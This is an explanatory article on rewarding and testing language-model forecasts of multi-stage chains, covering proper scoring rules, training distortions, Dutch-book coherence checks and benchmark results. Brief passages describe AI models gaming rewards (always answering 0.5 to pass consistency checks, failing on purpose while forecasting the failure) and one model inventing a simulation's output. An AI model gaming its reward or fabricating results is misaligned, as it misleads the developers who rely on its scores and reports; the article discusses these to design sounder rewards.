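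*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that good calibration at every stage doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole chain. Suppose half of all projects pass each of two stages with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.5. A forecaster tells the two kinds apart at stage one, but gives every project that reaches stage two the average chance of passing it, 0.757. These forecasts are calibrated at both stages. But multiplying them gives the strong projects a 0.68 chance of passing both, when the true chance is 0.81, and the weak projects a 0.38 chance, when the true chance is 0.25. A developer who chose between trained models by their calibration at each stage would miss this error.

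### How a training algorithm can spoil a proper reward

A reward can stop being proper if the algorithm rescales it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, takes the reward for each answer to a question, subtracts the average reward across the answers, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the subtraction is harmless but the division can change which forecast the model is trained to report, because the spread of the rewards depends on which outcome happened.

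When a model's answers cluster around one report, their rewards are more spread out if the less expected outcome occurs. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the corrections that should follow surprising outcomes. With many answers per question, training pulls the report towards the true odds multiplied by the odds the model already reports. If the model correctly gives stage one of the three-stage plan a 0.8 chance, training pulls that report towards odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 0.94. The correct 0.75 for stage two moves towards 0.9, and the 0.5 for stage three doesn't change. The implied chance of overall success moves from 0.3 towards 0.42, and this target keeps rising as the reports rise.

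Ye's and Turtel's teams both leave out the division. When Ye's team put it back, the model's probabilities got worse but it picked the right outcome about as often, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would probably not notice the decline.

Luck also interferes with learning. If a die lands on six, an answer that gave six a probability of 1 gets the highest reward, and the correct answer of 1/6 gets a low one. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured this effect with school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for matching the right number. Another treated that number as a percentage chance, drew a yes or no at random, and rewarded the model for being close to 100 for yes or 0 for no. One run of the random version learned almost as well as the version trained on the right numbers, and another ended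 up closer to a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

This problem is worst in the late stages of a chain. If each of ten stages has a 0.8 chance of success, only about 950 of 7,076 plans reach the tenth stage and provide an outcome for it. Levy's remedy was to train on market prices instead of outcomes, which removes the luck. But this teaches a model to agree with the market, and very few conditional questions have an actively traded market.

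### What separate rewards can't teach

Rewarding separate marginal forecasts can't teach a model how events depend on one another, and scoring those forecasts can't assess its beliefs about that dependence. A model may still reason about the dependence, because a good marginal forecast for stage two requires both the chance of reaching that stage and the chance of passing it once there. But only the product of the two affects the reward, so a model that multiplies 0.8 by 0.75 gets the same reward as one that multiplies 0.6 by 1.

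The developer therefore has to include some joint or conditional questions. Current models seem to be weaker on these. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), adding questions about joint events made the models' probabilities less coherent.

### Very small probabilities

Probabilities shrink quickly in a chain. Ten stages, each with two equally likely outcomes, produce 1,024 branches with a probability of about 0.00098 each. Turtel and colleagues clipped all forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the log reward could never fall below −6.9. That is sensible for single news events, but in a joint forecast of the ten-stage chain, every branch falls below the 0.001 floor. A model would therefore get the same reward for giving a branch its correct probability as for giving it one in a billion.

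A floor on each branch's probability can also make dishonest forecasts score better than honest ones. Ye and colleagues note that a log score with such a floor isn't exactly proper when there are several outcomes. Suppose all 1,024 branches are equally likely, and the rule treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. An honest forecast scores −6.91. A forecast that assigns zero probability to 656 randomly chosen branches and divides the probability equally among the other 368 scores −5.91 about 36% of the time and −6.91 otherwise, for an average of −6.55. Training on this reward would teach a model to rule out most branches for no reason. Clipping the conditional forecasts instead avoids this, since in this chain they are all 0.5, well above the floor.

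The Brier score needs no floor, but its insensitivity to differences between small probabilities matters in training too. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and the model reports 0.01, the expected excess Brier score is 0.00008, compared with 0.0067 nats under the log score. Because the two scores have different units, it is fairer to compare each penalty with the penalty for an error on an even-odds event. The Brier score penalizes the tenfold error as much as reporting 0.509 for an even-odds event, while the log score penalizes it as much as reporting 0.558. Training on a mixture of questions with the Brier score therefore rewards a model little for improving its forecasts of rare events.

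Paleka and colleagues give an example of the same imbalance in a benchmark where half the questions are coin tosses and half have a 5% chance of a yes. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but knows nothing about the coin tosses, gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows only that the rare events have a 5% chance, but lowers the Brier score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better average, about 0.10.

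Errors multiply along a chain. If a model gives an unlikely stage ten times its true probability, it also overestimates every branch beyond that stage tenfold, and a second such error raises this to a hundredfold. The log score with clipped conditional probabilities is the better reward for forecasts of rare branches.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Training also depends on correctly recorded outcomes. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions that an AI search tool resolved. They analyze a simple case where the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share *η* of the recorded outcomes is wrong. A forecaster who reports the true probability but never goes closer than 2*η*/(1 + 2*η*) to 0 or 1 then gets a better expected log score than one who always reports the true probability. With 5% errors, that forecaster stays between 0.09 and 0.91.

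The report that earns the most is the probability that the evaluator will record a yes,

$$\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p.$$

Under every strictly proper rule, including the Brier score, the best report is the probability that an event will be recorded as having happened. If 1% of records are wrong, the best report for an event with a true probability of 0.001 is 0.011, about eleven times too high. For likely stages, the best report is too low. Ten stages that each succeed with probability 0.99 have a 0.90 chance of all succeeding. A model that learned from records with 1% errors would put this chance at 0.82, and one that learned from records with 5% errors would put it at 0.54.

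If the developer knows the error rate, they can correct for it by putting the model's report through the formula above before scoring it, which makes the true probability the best report again. But in practice the rate probably varies between questions. The structure of a chain helps expose some errors, since a plan that passed stage two can't have failed at stage one.

### Right-or-wrong grading

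The usual reward for training language models on maths or coding is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this reward targets accuracy instead of honest probabilities, and so predicts that the resulting model will be overconfident. A model asked how the three-stage plan will end earns the most reward by always naming one of the two most likely endings, which each have a probability of 0.3. If the developer then uses its answers as scenarios, they will leave out failures at stages one and two, which make up 40% of real outcomes.

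The same paper gives a fix, which is to subtract the probability that the model gave to its sampled answer from the 1 or 0. The average update is then the same as under the Brier score, and the developer needs only the probability of the one ending the model sampled, not a full list. Like the joint Brier score, this method still gives little weight to late stages.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have models give an answer and a confidence *q* that it is correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on the confidence. This has the same form as Oesterheld and Conitzer's payment for an adviser. If the answer is correct with probability *p*, the expected reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting *p* as its confidence.

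The log score fails in this role because its penalties have no limit. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. An honest answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An honest answer does worse on average than the deliberate mistake whenever its chance of being right is below about 0.65, as it is for every possible answer about how the three-stage plan will end.

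Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The right-or-wrong reward gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term gave 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03. On six other datasets, right-or-wrong training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the combined reward lowered it to 0.21, which is still poor. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same combined reward.

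This method produces one answer and one probability. For the three-stage plan, an ideal model would name one ending and give it a 0.3 chance, without describing the outcomes that make up the other 0.7. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) partly addresses this by training models to give a set of plausible answers. On medical and general questions, these models found correct alternatives that the usual training missed, but the top choice was right more often for models trained to give a single answer.

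### Absolute error and the Brier Index

Absolute error rewards exaggeration, but it is easy to understand and can become a reward by accident. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, as a percentage. For a single question, the square root of (*q* − *y*)² is the absolute error. The index became the main measure on ForecastBench. The post originally called it strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores, but two readers objected, and the researchers corrected the mistake in March 2026.

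The ForecastBench ranking didn't change, because the index takes the square root only after averaging over all the questions. The incentive to exaggerate also shrinks as the number of independent questions grows. With ten questions that each have a 0.7 chance of resolving yes, the best report is already very close to 0.7.

Dependent outcomes weaken that reassurance. If ten outcomes always turn out the same way and a forecaster gives them all the same probability, the average Brier score equals the Brier score on any one of them, and its square root is the absolute error again. The best report is then 1, however many such outcomes there are. The index is therefore fine for presenting results from a varied benchmark, but a developer shouldn't use it as the reward for each question or each chain. Dividing a plan's reward by the number of stages it reached also distorts reports.

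### Scheduled sampling

One improper method, scheduled sampling, arose from training on sequences. A language model normally learns to predict each word from the real words before it, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling in 2015 to prepare models for this. During training, it sometimes replaces a real word with one the model generated, then scores the model's next prediction against the real next word.

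Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this teaches the wrong joint distribution. For two-step sequences, suppose the algorithm keeps the real first step with probability *ε* and otherwise replaces it. The replacement carries no information about what really followed, so in those cases the best prediction is the marginal probability of the second step. If the model's forecast of the first step is correct, its best overall forecast of the second step after seeing *z* is

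$$\varepsilon\,P(\text{success}\mid z)+(1-\varepsilon)\,P(\text{success}).$$

In the three-stage plan, stage two succeeds with probability 0.75 after a success at stage one, 0 after a failure, and 0.6 overall. With *ε* = 0.5, the model learns to forecast 0.675 after a success and 0.3 after a failure. The marginal forecast is still right, since 0.8 × 0.675 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6, but the forecasts reflect only half of stage two's dependence on stage one. As *ε* falls to zero at the end of the schedule, the model learns to forecast 0.6 whatever happened at stage one.

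Scheduled sampling had nevertheless contributed to a winning entry in an image-captioning contest. Huszár speculated that training had stopped before the flaw took full effect. *Professor Forcing* (2016) agreed that scheduled sampling doesn't recover the true distribution, but noted that it helps on some tasks.

A developer could make the same mistake with a forecasting system by letting it generate its own stage-one outcome and then scoring the resulting stage-two forecast against the real outcome. Each conditional forecast has to start from what actually happened in the earlier stages.

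### Training on forecasts at every step

Several recent projects train or evaluate a forecast at every step of a process. The closest to the three-stage plan is *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, in which Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) trained predictors to estimate a robot's chance of success throughout its attempt at a task. Rather than compare every estimate with the final result, they trained each one to match the estimate at the next step, a reinforcement learning technique called temporal-difference learning.

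In the three-stage plan, the chance of overall success is 0.3 at the start and 0.375 after stage one succeeds. The first estimate should equal the weighted average of the possible next estimates, which is 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.3. The next estimate is either 0.375 or 0, with a variance of 0.0225, while the final result is either 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.21. Luck therefore affects training less when the target is the next estimate, but an error in a later estimate spreads to the earlier ones. In tests with several robot-control models, training on the next estimate gave better Brier scores throughout the attempts than training on the final result.

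In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) score AI agents that report their chance of success after each action. The total is a weighted sum of proper scores, one for each report, with more weight on early steps. They prove that this total is strictly proper if the evaluator fixes the weights in advance. In their experiments, however, they rescale the weights to the actual length of each run, so the first report has a weight of 0.5 in a three-step run and 0.2 in a nine-step run. If failures took three steps and successes nine, an agent with an even chance of success would get the best expected score by first reporting 0.29 instead of 0.5. Weights based on the maximum permitted length would avoid this.

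Such a score also shouldn't be an agent's only reward. An agent that fails on purpose and forecasts its failure gets a perfect score, so the developer has to reward success as well, as Damani and colleagues do.

Process reward models, which grade partial solutions to a problem, are a related case. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) treats each grade as the probability that the solution will end up correct, and finds that leading models' grades are often too high.

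Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for news and forecast the same world event on several dates, with a Brier reward for each date. Their training set contained 1,028 events and 3,965 forecasts. On held-out events, the model's Brier score, which adds up the errors over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and training on several dates consistently beat training on one. The model learned to update as evidence arrived, but each question had a single outcome. Yuan and colleagues trained on clusters of related questions and penalized contradictory forecasts, but their Brier reward covered only the original question in each cluster.

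## Are AI forecasts of linked outcomes consistent with one another?

A forecaster who gives the three stages of the plan chances of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5 is committed to a 0.3 chance of overall success. If the same forecaster, asked directly, puts overall success at 0.4, at least one of the four numbers must be wrong, and an evaluator can tell this before the plan starts.

If the forecaster will take either side of any bet at the stated probabilities, an opponent can use the contradiction to make a guaranteed profit. The opponent sells the forecaster a contract for 0.4 that pays 1 if the whole plan succeeds, then bets 0.3 on stage one. If stage one succeeds, the bet pays 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The opponent bets that on stage two, which pays 0.375/0.75 = 0.5 if it succeeds, and then bets the 0.5 on stage three, which pays 0.5/0.5 = 1 if it succeeds, enough to pay what the opponent owes on the contract.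 If any stage fails, the opponent loses the 0.3 but owes nothing. The opponent makes 0.1 in either case.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that stated probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. It is easy to prove that coherent probabilities rule out a Dutch book. If the probabilities all come from one distribution, every bet at those odds has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that always won would have a positive expected profit, so no such combination exists.

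The other half uses geometry. The stated probabilities are the coordinates of a point. Each possible course of events is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The weighted averages of these points form a region that contains exactly the coherent forecasts. If a forecast lies outside this region, a plane can separate it from the whole region, and the plane's coefficients are the stakes of a Dutch book.

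A forecaster can give any conditional probability at each point in a chain without contradiction. To test whether the forecasts are consistent, an evaluator also has to ask for a probability that those answers imply, such as the overall chance that stage three succeeds.

### The largest sure profit

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit an opponent could guarantee. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event *i*, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The opponent stakes $b_i$ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The measure is

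$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The opponent chooses the stakes that maximize the guaranteed profit, which is the profit in the worst outcome. The limit on the total stake keeps this profit finite. This problem is a linear program, a type of optimization that computers solve routinely. For each outcome, one constraint requires the bets to earn at least the guaranteed profit.

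In one example, a model forecast how far a stock would move the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. The opponent stakes a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges and a third against the wide one. The payouts always cancel, leaving a sure profit of 0.0334/3, or about 0.011.

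The largest sure profit also equals the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a correction is the largest change to any single probability. Here, adding 0.011 to the probability of each narrow range and subtracting 0.011 from that of the wide one removes the contradiction. If the sure profit were 0.2, at least one probability would have to change by 0.2 or more.

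### Fifteen models on the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar showed models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with edges at −1, 0 and 1, and asked about every range and every combination of two or three ranges, which makes 14 questions. They asked each question in a separate session. They used two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025, for a total of 100 cases.

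The average sure profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, nearly a hundredfold difference. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The models' Brier scores fall in a narrow range partly because daily returns are hard to predict. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the curve exactly would still expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 questions. Nearly all of every model's score therefore came from randomness that no forecaster could have predicted, and excess scores might have shown much larger differences between the models.

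GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days. With two stocks, adding 16 questions about both together raised its average sure profit by 0.0024, more than its entire average in the original test. Some increase was likely because extra questions can never reduce the largest sure profit, so the researchers also compared sets with the same number of questions. Sets in which several joint probabilities had to add up to a single-event probability had a higher average sure profit than sets without that requirement, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

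Random variation explains little of this inconsistency. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times on 95% of the original questions, so averaging its answers barely helped. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the question made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and some such remarks raised the sure profit about tenfold.

The test also works on questions that nobody can score yet. When the researchers asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average sure profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for next-day returns.

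### Ten checks on questions about the news

Most questions about the world don't have answers that fall into numerical ranges, as stock returns do. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions from forecasting platforms and news articles and had a language model write logically related versions. They asked each forecaster about every version separately. One of their ten checks tests the multiplication rule for a three-stage chain.

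They too measured the sure profit, but against a market maker based on the log score, which penalizes contradictions near 0 and 1 more heavily. A forecaster failed a check if the profit was at least 0.01, roughly the profit from giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The table covers four of the checks. In each cell, the first figure is for the platform questions and the second for the news questions. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores.

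| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation with Brier score | Failures by o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | The two probabilities add up to 1 | 0.60, −0.36 | 58%, 52% |
| Two linked events | A × (B given A) = both | 0.92, 0.71 | 41%, 66% |
| Three linked events | A × (B given A) × (C given A and B) = all three | 0.78, 0.75 | 30%, 54% |
| Averaging over a condition | The forecasts for A with and without B, weighted by B's chance, average to A | 0.20, −0.11 | 47%, 45% |

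OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of its day, failed the three-event check on more than half of the news questions. The two checks that multiply conditional probabilities were also among the best predictors of accuracy, which makes them useful for forecasts of chains whose outcomes are years away. But the study covered only a few models, and part of the correlation probably exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

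Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by removing contradictions. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, found the consistent probabilities that would earn a bettor the most against its answers, and reported those instead. This made the forecasts more consistent on the check the program used, but it didn't reliably help on other checks or improve accuracy.

### One conversation or many

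In both studies, models answered each question separately, but they are much more consistent when they can see their earlier answers. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 next-day questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding alone would cause.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern in forecasts of politics, economics and other subjects. They tested three models on 30 groups of related questions based on ForecastBench. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the forecasts for most groups allowed a Dutch book under nearly every kind of check. When they asked the questions together in a single chat, that share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

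When a model answers related questions in a single chat, it may seem to understand how the events are linked better than it does. A model that has just given an event a 0.7 chance can give its opposite 0.3 by subtraction, even if 0.7 was a poor estimate. Asking each question in a separate chat is a harder test of whether the answers reflect the same picture of the world. It also matches how people often use these systems, with one team asking about stage two in March and another about the whole plan in April.

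### Changing a forecast over time

Coherence also limits how forecasts can change. A rational forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, which is called the *martingale property*. For example, the three-stage plan's 0.3 chance of success is the weighted average of the values it can take after stage one. A forecaster who expects to be more optimistic next week should therefore raise their forecast now.

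He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this property as models reasoned about a question. Another model read each step of the reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed. The researchers then fitted the line

$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,b_{\text{before}}+\text{error}$$

and used the slope $\beta_1$ as the score. A rational reasoner's slope should be about zero, because the current probability shouldn't predict the direction of the next change. If the slope is positive, high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model becomes more convinced of whatever it already thought.

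The study tested six models with three kinds of prompt on forecasting questions, arguments about values, and decisions on academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. It averaged 0.037 per step on the forecasting questions. At that rate, the gap between two forecasts that began at 0.3 and 0.7 would grow from 0.40 to about 0.58 in ten steps. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

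A positive slope can also arise if the first estimates were not extreme enough and the later ones are right, so the slope alone doesn't show that reasoning made the forecasts worse. Accuracy is better evidence, and the combinations with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. But many of these models forecast about as well as someone who always says 0.5, so the finding may not apply to today's best systems. The score also fails to detect some faults, since the slope is zero for a forecaster who adds 0.1 to every probability at each step and for one who never changes a forecast.

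Models can also change their forecasts too little in response to outside news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired Metaculus questions with news articles and compared how far models and the Metaculus crowd moved their forecasts. The models often moved in the right direction, but much less than the crowd. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the crowd may have been reacting to something other than the chosen article. ForecastBench-Sim tested newer models and found that their updates were the wrong size but not consistently too small.

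Arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle when models update probabilities. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, gave models all the relevant probabilities, and asked them to identify a protein from the results. The models' probabilities soon strayed far from the correct ones when they didn't reason step by step, but recent models were almost exact when they did. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right method but made up the simulation's output. It came close to the correct answers once it could run code. Real forecasters have to estimate the probabilities that this experiment supplied, so their forecasts can still be wrong even if their arithmetic is right.

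### ForecastBench's paired questions

The original ForecastBench tested joint forecasts by pairing ordinary questions from the same source. These pairs made up half of the 1,000 questions in each round. For each pair, a model had to give a probability for each of four combinations: both events happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. If the questions came from a regularly updated dataset, Karger and colleagues asked for these probabilities for eight dates, which made 32 forecasts per pair. They scored each combination as a separate yes/no event with the Brier score.

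People were asked only the single questions, because superforecasters' time was too expensive. For each pair, the researchers multiplied each group's forecasts for the two events, as though the events were independent. On a set that mixed single and paired questions, superforecasters scored 0.076, the general public 0.096, and the best model, GPT-4o, 0.130.

The table gives Brier scores separately for the two kinds of dataset question, to show where the models went wrong. The scores for pairs are calculated from the published averages and question counts.

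| Forecaster | Single questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (multiplied for pairs) | 0.118 | 0.082 |
| General public (multiplied for pairs) | 0.153 | 0.108 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4o | 0.161 | 0.179 |
| Equal probability for every possibility | 0.250 | 0.188 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the public on single questions but did far worse on pairs. It would almost certainly have done better by multiplying its separate forecasts for the two questions. GPT-4o's forecasts for pairs were barely better than giving each combination a probability of 0.25.

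Karger and colleagues say that assuming independence understates how well people could do. That is true for related events, but many pairs drawn from the same source have little to do with each other, so multiplying their probabilities is correct. The result is therefore strong evidence that models from 2024 gave inconsistent answers, but much weaker evidence about whether people or models better understand how events depend on one another.

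ForecastBench has since dropped the pairs from its rounds. In *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe rounds of 500 questions after the benchmark's 2025 relaunch, half from markets and half from datasets, but they don't mention pairs. A plausible reason for the change is the number of forecasts the pairs required, 9,000 of the roughly 11,250 that each model had to make per round. The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench therefore doesn't cover joint forecasts.

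### Multiplying the stages or judging the whole

When the product of the stage forecasts differs from a direct forecast of the whole chain, the difference doesn't show which to trust. People make errors in both directions.

Direct forecasts can be too high because a detailed story sounds plausible. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave 0.47% to such a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the break alone, and judging them to be is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

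Multiplying the probabilities of each stage in a chain can give too low a probability for the final outcome. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, though one surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps.

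Yudkowsky argues that people hesitate to give any stage a probability near 1. If six stages each have a 0.95 chance, the plan succeeds 74% of the time, but a cautious forecaster who says 0.85 for each will put it at 38%. He also argues that people forget how much each success should change their estimate for the next stage. Suppose half of all plans are strong and pass each of six stages with probability 0.9, while the rest pass each with probability 0.5. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind a plan is should give the first stage 0.7. Using 0.7 for every stage gives a 12% chance of overall success, but the true figure is 27%, because a plan that has passed five stages is probably strong and has a 0.88 chance of passing the sixth. Finally, he notes that a list of stages may leave out other routes to the same result.

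The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
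| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in highly damaging ways | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The product of the probabilities is about 5%, but it changes a lot if they are all too high or all too low. Adding 0.1 to each of the first five raises the product to 12%, and subtracting 0.1 from each lowers it to under 2%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

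Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so he avoided the mistake of multiplying marginal forecasts. But it is hard to clearly imagine a world in which four alarming premises have already come true and then judge the fifth. The premises also describe only one route to disaster, so their product doesn't estimate all the risk from AI. Someone who objects to 5% because it feels too low, though, may be relying on the kind of intuition that misled Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

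An evaluator can look for the multiple-stage fallacy in an AI system by dividing the same plan into finer stages. If the system gives a stage a 0.9 chance, then gives each of its two halves 0.9, its forecast for that stage has fallen to 0.81 although the plan hasn't changed. The evaluator needs outcomes to find out which forecast is more accurate. If the true chance of overall success is 0.3, the evaluator needs about 350 similar plans for the expected gap in log score between forecasts of 0.3 and 0.4 to reach twice its standard error.

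### Coherent but wrong

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. For example, a forecaster who gives each stage of the three-stage plan a 0.99 chance, and the whole plan a 0.97 chance, is coherent but badly wrong.

Removing contradictions guarantees a better Brier score, but the improvement is often small. In the stock example, moving each of the three probabilities by 0.011 makes them consistent and reduces the total loss by 0.0004, whatever the stock does. The guaranteed gain is the squared distance to the nearest coherent forecast, so it is very small when the contradictions are small. Even a sure profit of 0.2 on the 14 stock questions may guarantee an improvement of only about 0.006 per question. For example, suppose a model gives an event and its opposite 0.7 each, while its other answers fit a probability of 0.5 for both. Correcting the two to 0.5 improves the score by that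 amount. Being consistently overconfident can worsen a model's score far more.

Training on coherence is still attractive because it doesn't require outcomes, so it can use questions about branches that never occur. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding a model for a whole set of answers, using the linear program to measure exactly how consistent they are. This might teach the model to consider related events even when a user asks about only one.

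A reward for consistency alone is easy to exploit. A model that always forecasts 0.5 passes several of the checks that Paleka and colleagues used. They suggest choosing checks at random, or training a second model to find the first model's most likely contradictions. Either would make it harder for a model to pass without being consistent overall, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

Combining the two kinds of reward is safer. If a developer adds a penalty for incoherence to a proper score, a forecaster with coherent beliefs still does best by reporting them, because honest reports maximize the expected score and incur no penalty. He and colleagues propose using their martingale score in training as well. This requires more care, because a model could avoid the penalty by ignoring new evidence, and in a small batch of questions even a rational forecaster's slope will differ from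 zero by chance.
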